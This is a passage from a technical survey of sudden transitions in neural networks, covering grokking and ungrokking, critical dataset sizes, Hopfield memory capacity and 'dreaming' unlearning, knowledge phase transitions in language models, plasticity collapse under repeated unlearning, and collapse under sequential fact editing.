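Varma and colleagues explain the delay using two kinds of circuit. A circuit here is a mechanism inside the network that turns an input into a score for each possible answer. A memorising circuit stores the answers to the training sums and doesn't help with other sums. A generalising circuit applies a rule. For modular addition, the rule treats numbers as rotations and scores each answer c by adding terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few whole numbers k. Every term equals 1, its maximum, when c is correct, but at least some are usually much lower when c is wrong.

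Both circuits fit the training sums, so accuracy on those sums does not favour either. The difference comes from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The full loss is

L = L_data + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_data is the usual loss on the training examples, ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and α is the strength of the weight decay. Even when every answer is correct, a network can lower L_data by becoming more confident. It usually does so by enlarging its weights, which raises the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with a smaller weight norm. Training with weight decay strengthens efficient circuits at the expense of inefficient ones.

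On this account, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and training then gradually shifts weight to the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two lookup tables. The test loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, and it fell without a delay when both could grow equally fast.

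### Why the costs cross

A network that has learned the general rule can already predict the answer to a new training example, so it doesn't have to change, whereas a network that has only memorised must store the new answer, which takes larger weights. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the rule's efficiency stays the same. With only a few examples, memorising should be more efficient than the rule. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient.

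To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn, and others on datasets large enough for the cosine rule to produce almost all of the output. As the number of examples rose, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same confidence, while the generalising networks did not.

The following example uses made-up costs. Suppose the rule needs a weight norm of 10 for a certain confidence, however many examples there are, and memorising D examples needs a norm of D/100. The costs cross at 1,000 examples. What happens around that point depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. Let multiplying its weights by c multiply its output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues prove that for κ below 2, training gives each circuit a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the norm it needs. For κ of 2 or more, the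 more efficient circuit takes over completely. With κ = 1.2, the value in their simulation, the exponent is −3:

| Examples | Norm for memorising | Norm for the rule | Rule's share of the output, κ = 1.2 | Rule's share, κ ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 11% | 0% |
| 900 | 9 | 10 | 42% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% | Tie |
| 1,100 | 11 | 10 | 57% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 89% | 100% |

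The strength of the weight decay, α, does not affect these shares, so the critical size should not depend on it either.

With κ = 1.2, the rule's share changes gradually, but test accuracy would still jump. On a new sum, the rule raises the score of the right answer, while the memorising circuit in this simplified model raises the score of a wrong one. The network picks the answer with the highest score, so it switches from always wrong to always right when the rule's share passes 50%.

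### Ungrokking

The account predicts that a network will lose a rule it has learned if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and tested it by training networks on all the sums and then on only a subset. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 sums, with ten seeds for each size.

On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the networks still got every training sum right. Some subsets of 800 to 1,000 sums left test accuracy at about 70%. The final test accuracy hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay. Varma and colleagues saw a similar fall in many of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried. They had predicted these results, which therefore support the theory more strongly than an explanation of grokking after the fact would.

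Their continuous measure, the ratio of the rule's score to the memorising circuit's score for the correct answer, rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude, although they describe the fall in accuracy as a phase transition. Ungrokking therefore resembles the κ = 1.2 case, in which accuracy makes a gradual shift look more abrupt than it is. Their modular arithmetic experiments all used the prime 113, so they cannot show whether ungrokking becomes sharper with larger primes, as the transition did when Bi and colleagues trained networks from scratch.

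### Semi-grokking and the starting point

Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mixture of the two circuits and reach only partial test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 new networks, each trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one with 83% test accuracy.

Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 sums reached 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Its weight norm dropped suddenly at the same time, perhaps because training had produced a more efficient version of the rule. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training.

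The critical size also seems to depend on where training starts. One network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% accuracy, but networks that already had the rule kept about that accuracy with half as many. The simplest explanation is that the networks trained from random weights had not finished learning, since they ended with a higher training loss on the same small datasets. The time needed to grok grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, so waiting for the gap to close may be impractical. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept" for this reason. The gap also resembles hysteresis, which can occur at a first-order transition, and a statistical-physics theory cited by Bi and colleagues treats grokking as first-order.

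### Running out of time, and chance

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the critical size for modular addition at about 25% of the sums, because none of their networks grokked with that much or less. Their runs lasted at most 30,000 passes, while the network that took 18 million passes to generalise had only 12% of the sums. The setups differed, but a minimum found in short runs could partly reflect the limit on training time.

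In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the weight norm at a chosen multiple ρ of the value at which networks normally grok. The time to grok grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% higher about doubled it. Networks with a high norm could still grok but needed longer training, so they seemed unable to grok in runs of fixed length.

Near the threshold, whether a network groks also depends on chance. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a network with about 12,000 weights to calculate ab + cd and keep only the last digit. Four of ten seeds grokked when trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and all ten did with 3,000. In a separate test, changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and hence the rounding, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 same-seed comparisons but did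 not detectably change the overall success rate. An experimenter with one run per dataset size could easily mistake such a reversal for the effect of removing data.

### Problems for the efficiency account

Networks can grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest gradient descent may itself have an effect similar to weight decay. Singh and colleagues found that weight norms increased during successful grokking, and reject the idea that grokking depends on a falling norm.

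They also got networks to generalise below the supposed critical size. They trained a network on addition modulo 107 to imitate the output probabilities of one that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The new network generalised from 20% of the sums, a fraction at which ordinary training had failed. The minimum number of examples therefore depends on how much the network learns from each one. A developer might be able to preserve a rule after deletion by training the new model to imitate the old one, but this could also pass on the information that was meant to be deleted.

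The finding that weight decay does not matter is also narrower than it seems, because the ungrokking experiments started from networks that already had the general rule. Weight decay did matter for networks that had to find the rule from scratch. As Ootani increased it, the share of networks that grokked rose from 20% to 90% and then dropped to zero. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found grokking only within a narrow range of weight decay. Weight decay can affect whether training reaches the rule in time without changing the dataset size at which the rule becomes more efficient than memorization.

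A network can lose its ability to generalise even when no data are removed. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on handwritten digits without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by 10 million, although it still classified every training image correctly. Weight decay made the fall smaller. An ungrokking experiment therefore needs a comparison network that trains for just as long on enough data. Varma and colleagues had this comparison, because the networks they trained on larger subsets kept the rule.

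### Withholding data compared with unlearning it

In ungrokking, no part of the objective rewards forgetting. The network does ordinary gradient descent on the remaining sums, but its accuracy on the missing ones falls. A network trained from scratch on the same small subset would probably lack the rule too, so this loss of accuracy is the result unlearning aims for.

Many unlearning methods train on the retain set, and the same process could in principle occur there. If the retain set were below the critical size for some rule, long enough training on it would erode the rule even if the forget term had no weight. Experimenters could check for this by training with the retain term alone.

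Typical deletion requests are unlikely to make a model lose a widely used rule. Varma and colleagues had to remove more than 90% of the sums to bring accuracy down to 70%, and unlearning runs are usually short. The risk is greater for a skill the model learned from a few documents, if most of them are in the forget set. This mechanism does not apply to a phone number, because it follows no rule that could replace memorising it. However, a model may need to see a fact a minimum number of times to learn it.

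### Critical data sizes in language models

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar threshold in small transformers that classify film reviews as positive or negative. To make grokking visible, they started with weights ten times the normal size and used weak weight decay. One network's test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until about 350,000 steps, then jumped to 87%.

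Test accuracy rose gradually with dataset size, from about 67% with few reviews to about 80%. The change was much more abrupt in the same study's modular addition experiments, where accuracy was below 50% with 1,500 sums and about 100% with 2,000. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%.

Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest number of examples that brings average test accuracy to a chosen level. Accuracy that rises steadily with dataset size can also reach that level, so a critical size in this sense does not require two regimes. It also need not be the size at which memorising and generalising are equally efficient.

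Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks needed more data to reach 80%. The efficiency account could explain this if larger networks memorise more efficiently. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) offers some support, because it found that larger networks memorised more of the 12,769 sums when the answers were random. But Zhu and colleagues note that larger language models normally do better with the same data, and they suspect their artificial setup caused the reversal.

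*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which generate text by repairing corrupted tokens. As the training set grew, the models recovered fewer tokens in training texts and more in unseen ones. Perplexity started very low, rose, and then fell as the models began to generalise. The study locates this shift from memorising to generalising only roughly.

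The number of different training tasks can also have a critical value. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. When there were few training tasks, the models first generalised to new tasks and later switched to memorising the training ones. The time before this switch grew roughly as (7,000 − K)^(−2), where K is the number of training tasks, so it would be 25 times as long for 6,300 tasks as for 3,500. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the switch never happens above about 7,000 tasks, but a second extrapolation, based on the fraction of tasks that the models memorised, put the threshold at about 5,000.

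These experiments compared models trained on different amounts or kinds of data. To test for ungrokking, researchers would need to take a language model that already generalises and continue training it on progressively smaller parts of the same data.

### Unlearning before and after grokking

A network's stage of training may also affect how well unlearning works. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied the same unlearning methods to an earlier and a later version of each network. Their main experiment tried to make the networks forget 15% of the pictures in two CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows the percent accuracy of ResNet, an image classifier, averaged over three runs. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained data and differ from them on forgotten data. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights that matter most for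 the forgotten data.

| Method | Version | Test pictures | Retained pictures | Forgotten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier | 73.7 | 79.3 | 86.3 |
| None | Later | 80.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | Earlier | 73.1 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| SCRUB | Later | 81.9 | 89.7 | 79.5 |
| Fisher forgetting | Earlier | 71.8 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| Fisher forgetting | Later | 80.9 | 99.4 | 80.4 |
| Gradient ascent | Earlier | 69.7 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
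| Gradient ascent | Later | 80.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |

The later version lost more accuracy on the forgotten pictures and ended with higher accuracy on everything else. In a smaller network, a method that combines gradient ascent and descent needed 5 to 8 steps on the later version and 15 to 20 on the earlier one. When the request covered half the pictures in the two classes, the difference in speed nearly disappeared. In that case, gradient ascent left the earlier version of ResNet with a test accuracy of only 12.4% and the later one with 16.0%.

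Liang and Li attribute the advantage to less overlap between how the network processes forgotten and retained data. The cosine similarity between the two sets' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.999 in the earlier ResNet and 0.426 in the later one. They report the same two values for photographs of house numbers. Even the earlier version classified every retained photograph correctly there, so a closer fit to the training data cannot fully explain the advantage. The result also agrees with Chang and Khanna's theory that a model is easier to dislodge when its retain and forget examples affect different weights.

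Grokking may not have caused the difference. Unlike a network that is about to grok modular addition, the earlier ResNet had not memorised its training set and already had a test accuracy of 73.7%. The comparison is therefore between a network stopped early and one trained five to six times as long. Training with SAM, which favours flat regions of the loss, gave much of the same benefit on the house numbers without grokking.

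Lower accuracy on the forgotten pictures is not always an improvement either. On the house numbers, a retrained network recognised 84.0% of the forgotten pictures, which was the target. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 11.8% in the earlier version and 6.4% in the later one, so both overshot, the later version by slightly more. But the later version kept about 48% accuracy on other pictures, compared with 25% to 29% for the earlier one.

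The language model Phi-1.5 did not grok the TOFU biographies as a whole, so Liang and Li compared individual examples. They called an example "locally grokked" if its loss hardly fell after the twentieth pass through the data, and "ungrokked" if its loss fell by more than 0.5 after that. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn 50 examples of one kind or the other. Extraction strength, which measures how easily the text can be drawn out of the model, fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for locally grokked examples and to 0.518 for ungrokked ones.

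These labels show when the model learned an example, not whether it switched from memorising to using a rule. The biographies are invented, so a general rule could capture little of their content. The examples learned early could also have been easier. Liang and Li argue against this by pointing out that the answers in those examples were slightly longer (157 characters on average, compared with 150), but length is a weak measure of difficulty.

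## Limited capacity as a cause of thresholds

In the modular-addition networks, a general rule competed with memorised answers, and the more efficient one dominated. An abrupt change could also come from a limit on how much a network can store. The theory of such limits is most precise for the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory from 1982. If it stores too many patterns, it suddenly can no longer recall any of them.

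### Stored patterns and the critical load

A Hopfield network has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1. A pattern is a list of N such values, which could represent a black-and-white picture. To store P patterns, Hebb's rule sets the weight between neurons i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ,

where ξ_i^μ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ. Each pattern raises the weight if the two neurons have the same value in it and lowers the weight if they differ. To recall a pattern, an experimenter sets the neurons to a damaged version of it and updates them one at a time. Each neuron takes the sign of its total input, Σ_j J_ij s_j, where s_j is the current state of neuron j. The updates end when no neuron changes any more. The order parameter is the overlap between the final state and the stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and close to 0 for an unrelated state.

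The control parameter is the load α = P/N. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, each neuron receives a signal of strength 1 towards its correct value, plus interference from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, the interference follows a bell curve with standard deviation √α. It outweighs the signal for 0.08% of neurons at a load of 0.10, 0.36% at 0.138 and 1.3% at 0.20. These shares rise smoothly, but every wrong neuron adds to the interference at the others. At low loads, the errors stop spreading while they are still few, but above the critical load they spread until the network loses the pattern.

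For very large networks without random noise, the equations that Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018) set out in *Dreaming neural networks* reduce to a single condition. The network can recall a pattern only if some positive number y satisfies

√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π)e^(−y²).

Here y measures the signal relative to the interference, and the error function erf(y) gives the overlap. The right-hand side never exceeds 0.525, so the equation has no solution when α is above 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 140 patterns. At the critical load the overlap is still 0.967, so only 1.6% of the neurons are wrong, but just above that load the overlap is zero.

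Simulations confirm that this is a real threshold. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, counted a pattern as recalled if at most 2% of its neurons changed. Beyond a load of 0.138, the number of recalled patterns fell more sharply in larger networks. When they rescaled the load axis by the square root of N, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. The 2% limit makes recall a pass-or-fail score, but the theory also predicts a jump in the overlap, which is a continuous measure.

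### A limit without a collapse

Limited capacity does not always lead to a collapse. Marinari and colleagues also simulated networks whose weights could not grow beyond fixed bounds, and new patterns gradually replaced the oldest ones. At a load of 0.4, an unbounded network recalls nothing, but a very large bounded one would still recall about 43 patterns per 1,000 neurons. However, bounding the weights lowers the network's maximum capacity.

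Fachechi and colleagues also point out that the jump becomes a continuous transition if most pairs of neurons have no connection, and they consider the sudden loss of all memories peculiar to fully connected networks. A language model has a very different structure, and weight decay often discourages its weights from growing. The Hopfield collapse is therefore weak evidence that a language model would collapse when it reaches its capacity.

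### Unlearning in a Hopfield network

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer introduced a form of unlearning for these networks in 1983. Their aim was to remove spurious memories, which are stable states that nobody stored. One example is the state in which each neuron takes the majority value of three stored patterns. Such mixtures become far more numerous than the stored patterns and can trap the network during recall. The procedure has four steps:

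1. Set the neurons to a random state.
2. Update them until they reach a stable state s.
3. Change each weight J_ij by −(ε/N)s_i s_j, where ε is the unlearning strength, to make that state less stable.
4. Repeat from a new random state.

From a random start, the network settles into a spurious memory more often than a well-stored pattern, so the procedure mostly weakens the spurious ones. The idea came from a hypothesis that dreaming does something similar in the brain, and researchers call each repetition a dream.

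In *Eigenvector dreaming*, Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023) tracked the stability of the stored patterns during this process. A neuron's stability in a pattern is its input in the direction of the correct value, relative to the size of its weights. If every stability is positive, the network stores all the patterns without error. At loads below about 0.59, the lowest stability rose above zero as the dreams accumulated, peaked and then fell below zero again. The network was best at repairing damaged patterns when the lowest stability first crossed zero, so further dreaming made repair worse even while every pattern was still stable.

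The limit of 0.59 applies to perfect recall. Marinari and colleagues roughly estimated the critical load with dreaming at 0.86 when errors are allowed in 2% of the neurons. A critical load therefore depends on how accurate recall has to be.

In simulations of 200 neurons by Marinari and colleagues, networks below the original critical load kept all their patterns at first but eventually lost them all as dreaming continued. This resembles an unlearned model whose utility holds up for a while and then collapses. However, the lowest stability in the experiments by Benedetti and colleagues declined continuously, so the first pattern can fail without any jump in stability. Marinari and colleagues compared the best recall reached during dreaming at several network sizes, but they plotted the later decline only for 200 neurons, so it is unclear whether the loss gets sharper in larger networks.

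### How a steady change can end in a sudden loss

Benedetti and colleagues' simplified version of dreaming shows how a long plateau can end abruptly. The weights form a matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the network favours different directions in its space of possible states. The stored patterns lie along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Each dream lowers the largest eigenvalue by ε, and a correction that keeps neurons from connecting to themselves raises all the eigenvalues slightly.

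Once enough dreams have made the large eigenvalues equal, further dreaming shrinks all the weights in the same proportion. A neuron uses only the sign of its input, so for loads below 0.5, recall stays the same until all the weights reach zero. This happens after P/ε dreams, or 40,000 dreams for 400 patterns, 1,000 neurons and ε = 0.01. In simulations, the steps overshoot zero and the stability oscillates.

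Here the performance score stays constant while the weights shrink steadily, so the coming loss would show in the size of the weights before it showed in the score. Random noise in the updates would end the plateau earlier, because the inputs shrink while the noise does not.

### Critical unlearning strength

Fachechi and colleagues combined the removal of spurious memories with reinforcement of the stored ones. If k is the number of earlier dreams, their update is

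J ← J + [ε/(1 + εk)](J − J²).

The J term reinforces and the J² term removes. They prove that the weights converge to an ideal matrix for storing the patterns if ε is below the critical strength

ε_c = 1/(‖C‖ − 1),

where C is the matrix of overlaps between stored patterns and ‖C‖ is its largest eigenvalue. The more the patterns resemble each other, the weaker each update has to be. For 100 random patterns in 1,000 neurons, ‖C‖ is about 1.73 and ε_c about 1.4.

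The largest eigenvalue of J starts at about 1.73 and should approach 1. With ε = 1, it drops to 0.46, then rises to 0.59 and 0.67 and continues towards 1. With ε = 2, the first step takes it past zero to −0.8, and the next two take it to −1.8 and −3.7. The critical strength therefore limits the size of each step, as in a numerical blow-up, and not how much the network can unlearn in total. An older rule without reinforcement has a critical strength of 1/(N‖J‖), or about 0.0006 for the same network.

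Below the critical strength, dreaming raises the capacity. The critical load rises from 0.138 to about 0.4 at t = 1 and about 0.8 at t = 5, where t is the total amount of dreaming (the number of dreams times ε). The theoretical maximum for networks of this kind is 1. Removal without reinforcement also raises the capacity, but the weights shrink and the network becomes less tolerant of noise. At low loads, the highest noise level at which it can recall anything falls as 1/(1 + t). The reinforcement term thus plays a similar role to the retain term in machine unlearning.

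### A phase diagram with unlearning

Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, calculated how unlearning shifts the boundaries between regimes. They replaced the repeated dreams with a formula,

J′ = J − ε(I − γJ)^(−1),

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a second setting of the unlearning rule. Their phase diagram plots load against temperature, which stands for random noise. In one region the network recalls stored patterns. In another, called the spin-glass phase, the neurons freeze into disordered states unrelated to any pattern. At high temperatures, noise prevents any lasting order.

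With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the critical load at zero temperature rises from about 0.14 to 0.272, and the spin-glass region shrinks. Capacity is very sensitive to both settings. On a map of ε against γ, high capacities form a narrow crescent with a maximum of about 0.4, so unlearning that is too weak or too strong gives less benefit. These figures are estimates, because the formula is an approximation and the calculation assumes replica symmetry, a simplification that can fail at low temperatures.

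Simulations that started from a stored pattern could stay partly aligned with it beyond the calculated critical load. Takeuchi and colleagues attribute this to a metastable state, which can persist even though another state is more stable. Metastable states produce hysteresis at first-order transitions, but they caution that the eventual loss of the metastable state need not itself be a first-order transition.

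Machine unlearning has a different goal, which is to remove chosen data. In a Hopfield network with Hebbian weights, subtracting ξ_i ξ_j/N from each weight removes the pattern ξ and leaves exactly the weights that Hebb's rule would have produced from the other patterns. This also lowers the load, which moves the network away from the critical value or, if it was overloaded, could let it regain its other patterns. The critical load of 0.138 is therefore a limit on learning. If removing data causes a collapse, the reason must be something other than the amount stored, such as an imprecise update.

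### Facts that compete with web text

Language models show a more relevant kind of capacity limit. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in varying sentences. The mixing ratio r is the share of biographies in the training text. The researchers counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence with exactly the right answer.

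With 320,000 biographies and a fixed mixing ratio r, small models learned almost nothing. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and this critical size was smaller when r was larger. Raising r at a fixed model size had a similar effect. A model with 70 million weights stayed near zero up to r = 0.25 and improved steadily above 0.3. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, was still near zero at 0.3 but reached 80% at 0.4. The larger model was not tested between 0.3 and 0.4, so it is unknown how gradually its accuracy rose.

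Training for longer barely helped at low ratios. At r = 0.2, the 70-million-weight model still scored near zero after 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. The results also held for different batch sizes, learning rates and learning-rate schedules. A similar jump occurred when the model had to learn to calculate the slope of a line between two points.

The smaller model could have stored all 320,000 biographies but used its capacity for web text instead, so a lack of room cannot explain these failures. Gu and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put the capacity of language models at about 2 bits per weight, or 140 million bits for the smaller model. Judging by the number of possible answers, the five facts in a biography contain fewer than 50 bits, so all the biographies together would need fewer than 16 million bits.

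### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues compare training to a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. Suppose there are three small items, each with a size of 3 and a value of 4, and one large item with a size of 10 and a value of 15. If the bag holds 9 units, the best choice is the three small items, with a total value of 12. If it holds 10 units, the best choice is the large item alone, so one extra unit of room changes the entire contents of the bag.

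Each item in this example is either included whole or left out. In the theory by Gu and colleagues, a model can instead store any number of facts, and it divides its capacity to minimize the total loss. Each unit of capacity used for biographies lowers the loss by the same amount until the model knows them all. Each additional unit used for web text lowers the loss by less than the one before, because the model learns the most useful regularities first.

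For example, suppose each unit spent on facts lowers the loss by 1, and 20 units are enough for all the facts. Suppose also that the nth unit spent on web text lowers the loss by 10,000/n². Web text is then the better use of capacity up to the hundredth unit:

| Total capacity | Spent on web text | Spent on facts | Share of facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
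| 110 | 100 | 10 | 50% |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | 100% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 100% |

As capacity rises by 20%, the share of facts in the model climbs steeply from none to all, but without a jump. Most neighbouring model sizes in the experiments differed by more than 20%, so this rise would have looked like a step.

The theory also doesn't predict that the change sharpens as the number of facts grows. At a fixed mixing ratio, adding facts means each is repeated less often, which raises the critical capacity. With the scaling that Gu and colleagues measured for web text, the critical capacity grows roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.78. The width of the rise is proportional to the number of facts, so the rise becomes wider relative to the critical capacity. With the number of facts as the system size, the theory therefore describes a steep crossover, although Gu and colleagues call the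 change a phase transition.

### The critical ratio and model size

The same argument predicts how the critical mixing ratio depends on model size. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−a), the benefit of one more unit falls as M^(−(a+1)). Facts become worth learning when their benefit exceeds this, which for small ratios gives

r_c ∝ 1/(pM^(a+1)),

where p is how often each fact appears within the biographies. The product rp is the frequency of a fact in the whole training text, so each model size has a minimum frequency below which it learns almost none of the facts.

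To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. For each model size, they went through the groups from most to least frequent and recorded the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This minimum frequency was proportional to M^(−1.152), close to the predicted M^(−1.283). Doubling the number of weights therefore lowered it by a factor of about 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend for facts from Wikipedia in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using page views as a rough measure of frequency.

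These results support the relation between frequency and model size. They provide little evidence of whether the change is abrupt, because even a smooth accuracy curve falls below 80% at some point. Gu and colleagues also expect jumps to be less obvious in ordinary data, where facts vary in difficulty and may each have a different minimum frequency.

### What the theory implies for removing data

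One experiment by Gu and colleagues did reduce the number of facts. They trained 410-million-weight models from scratch on random parts of the 1.28 million biographies, keeping r at 0.2. Accuracy here is the percentage of answers the model got right across the full set:

| Biographies used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 320,000 | 23.5% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |

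Using 80,000 fewer biographies raised accuracy from almost nothing to about 40%, because the remaining biographies filled the same share of the training text and so each appeared more often. An ordinary deletion request would not have this effect, since the developer would not normally repeat the remaining documents to replace the deleted ones.

A request could, however, remove some of the documents that mention a fact. Suppose a model needs 100 mentions per billion tokens to learn a fact, and the fact appears 110 times per billion. If a request removed 15 of those 110 mentions, 95 would remain, and a model retrained on the remaining data might not learn the fact. If it didn't, losing the fact would be the correct result, as it is for a general rule when the remaining data falls below the rule's critical dataset size.

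It is less clear what would happen to a model that already knows the fact. The theory describes the best use of capacity after sufficient training, and an unlearning run is usually too short to reach that point. Gu and colleagues continued training existing models, but only to add facts. The missing experiment is to take a model that learned the biographies at r = 0.4 and continue training it at r = 0.2. If the model forgot the biographies, the threshold would apply to forgetting as well as learning. If it still remembered them after long training, the result would depend on where training started, as it seemed to in the ungrokking experiments.

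The knapsack argument also suggests that forgetting frees capacity for other uses. That may not be true of many current unlearning methods. Relearning often brings the forgotten material back quickly, which is a sign that the model only suppressed it and was still using capacity to store it.

### Losing the ability to forget

Repeated unlearning may run into a different limit. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that received many removal requests in a row. They use "plasticity collapse" for a decline in the ability to forget while utility stays stable, unlike the loss of utility seen in other experiments. The collapse takes two forms, which are forward failure, where the model forgets data from later requests less well than data from earlier ones, and backward failure, where it recognises forgotten data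 again without retraining on them.

The proposed cause is that many requests change the weights along the same directions. For a linear model, Shi and colleagues prove that if the forget term outweighs the retain term along such a direction, each request multiplies the existing deviation by at least 1 + ρ, where ρ is a positive constant. With ρ = 0.05, the deviation grows at least 2.6-fold over 20 requests and 130-fold over 100. The model can remain useful only if something counteracts this growth. Later updates might avoid the shared directions, which would leave the newly requested data poorly forgotten, or they might move the weights back along those directions, which would undo earlier forgetting.

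The theorem covers only the growth and does not prove that training will counteract it. The weights could instead diverge and ruin the model, as they can under gradient ascent. The growth is also smooth, so the theory gives no critical number of requests.

Shi and colleagues tested five methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Each request was to remove either a random 1% of the training images or one whole class. With random images, accuracy on the forget set rose with successive requests for all five methods. By the last request, it was on average about 33% higher than when the same method handled a single request. With whole classes, three methods showed forward failure. The other two, random labelling and SalUn, a variant that changes only the most relevant weights, mainly showed backward failure. Under SalUn, the model began to recognise again most of the classes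 from roughly the 35th to the 60th request.

As forgetting got worse, the updates became smaller, and the share of each update that lay along the main shared direction fell. Shi and colleagues take this as direct support for their theory. But they estimated that direction from all the updates together, so the large early updates had the most influence on it. Later updates could match that direction less well for this reason alone.

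Fine-tuning, one of the methods, could also fail for a simpler reason. It trains only on the retain set and relies on the model to forget the rest. As the model fits the retain set better, its gradients shrink, and so do its updates. This could produce forward failure without any accumulated constraints.

Higher accuracy on a random forget set does not always mean that unlearning failed, because the target is roughly the accuracy on test images, not zero. It is stronger evidence of failure when the forget set is a whole class, because a model retrained without that class should almost never predict it.

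Results on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes, were less uniform. With random images, only random labelling and SalUn clearly showed forward failure. Two other methods damaged the model's utility too much to meet the definition, and the fifth had hardly forgotten anything even after a single request. Shi and colleagues call plasticity collapse universal, but these exceptions do not support that claim.

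The evidence from language models is also mixed. Over Tang and Khanna's four removals, forgetting got worse with their added term at full weight but improved with plain SimNPO. Shi and colleagues describe the loss of plasticity in the image classifiers as progressive, and report no critical number of requests at which a model can no longer forget.

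## Abrupt change under editing, pruning, fine-tuning and data poisoning

Besides making trained networks forget, developers correct single facts in them, remove neurons to reduce the computation a model needs, and fine-tune them on new material. An attacker can also change a model by adding harmful examples to its training data. Researchers have reported sudden changes in all four cases. If these changes resemble the ones in unlearning, the cause is probably how networks respond to altered weights or data, rather than something specific to forgetting.

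### Editing one fact after another

Fact editing replaces one association in a language model, such as the name of Porto's twin city, without retraining it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the weights of a single layer, while MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) spreads the change over several.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) many times in sequence. The control parameter was the number of edits, each of which inserted a false statement into the model. They used the editing method ROME on four random sets of 1,000 statements and another method, MEMIT, on a series of 2,000. About every ten edits, they tested how many earlier edits the model retained and how well it did four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was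 positive.

With ROME, almost every edit succeeded at first, although the edits increasingly disturbed related facts and the model slowly forgot earlier edits. Then a single edit caused the model to forget nearly all the earlier edits and fail the ordinary tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. This happened after as few as 100 edits in some series and as many as 1,000 in others. With MEMIT, sudden forgetting began after about 1,400 edits.

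Gupta and colleagues call the edit that breaks a model a disabling edit. To find out whether the earlier edits had contributed, they applied each disabling edit to an unedited model. With ROME, the unedited model broke too. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

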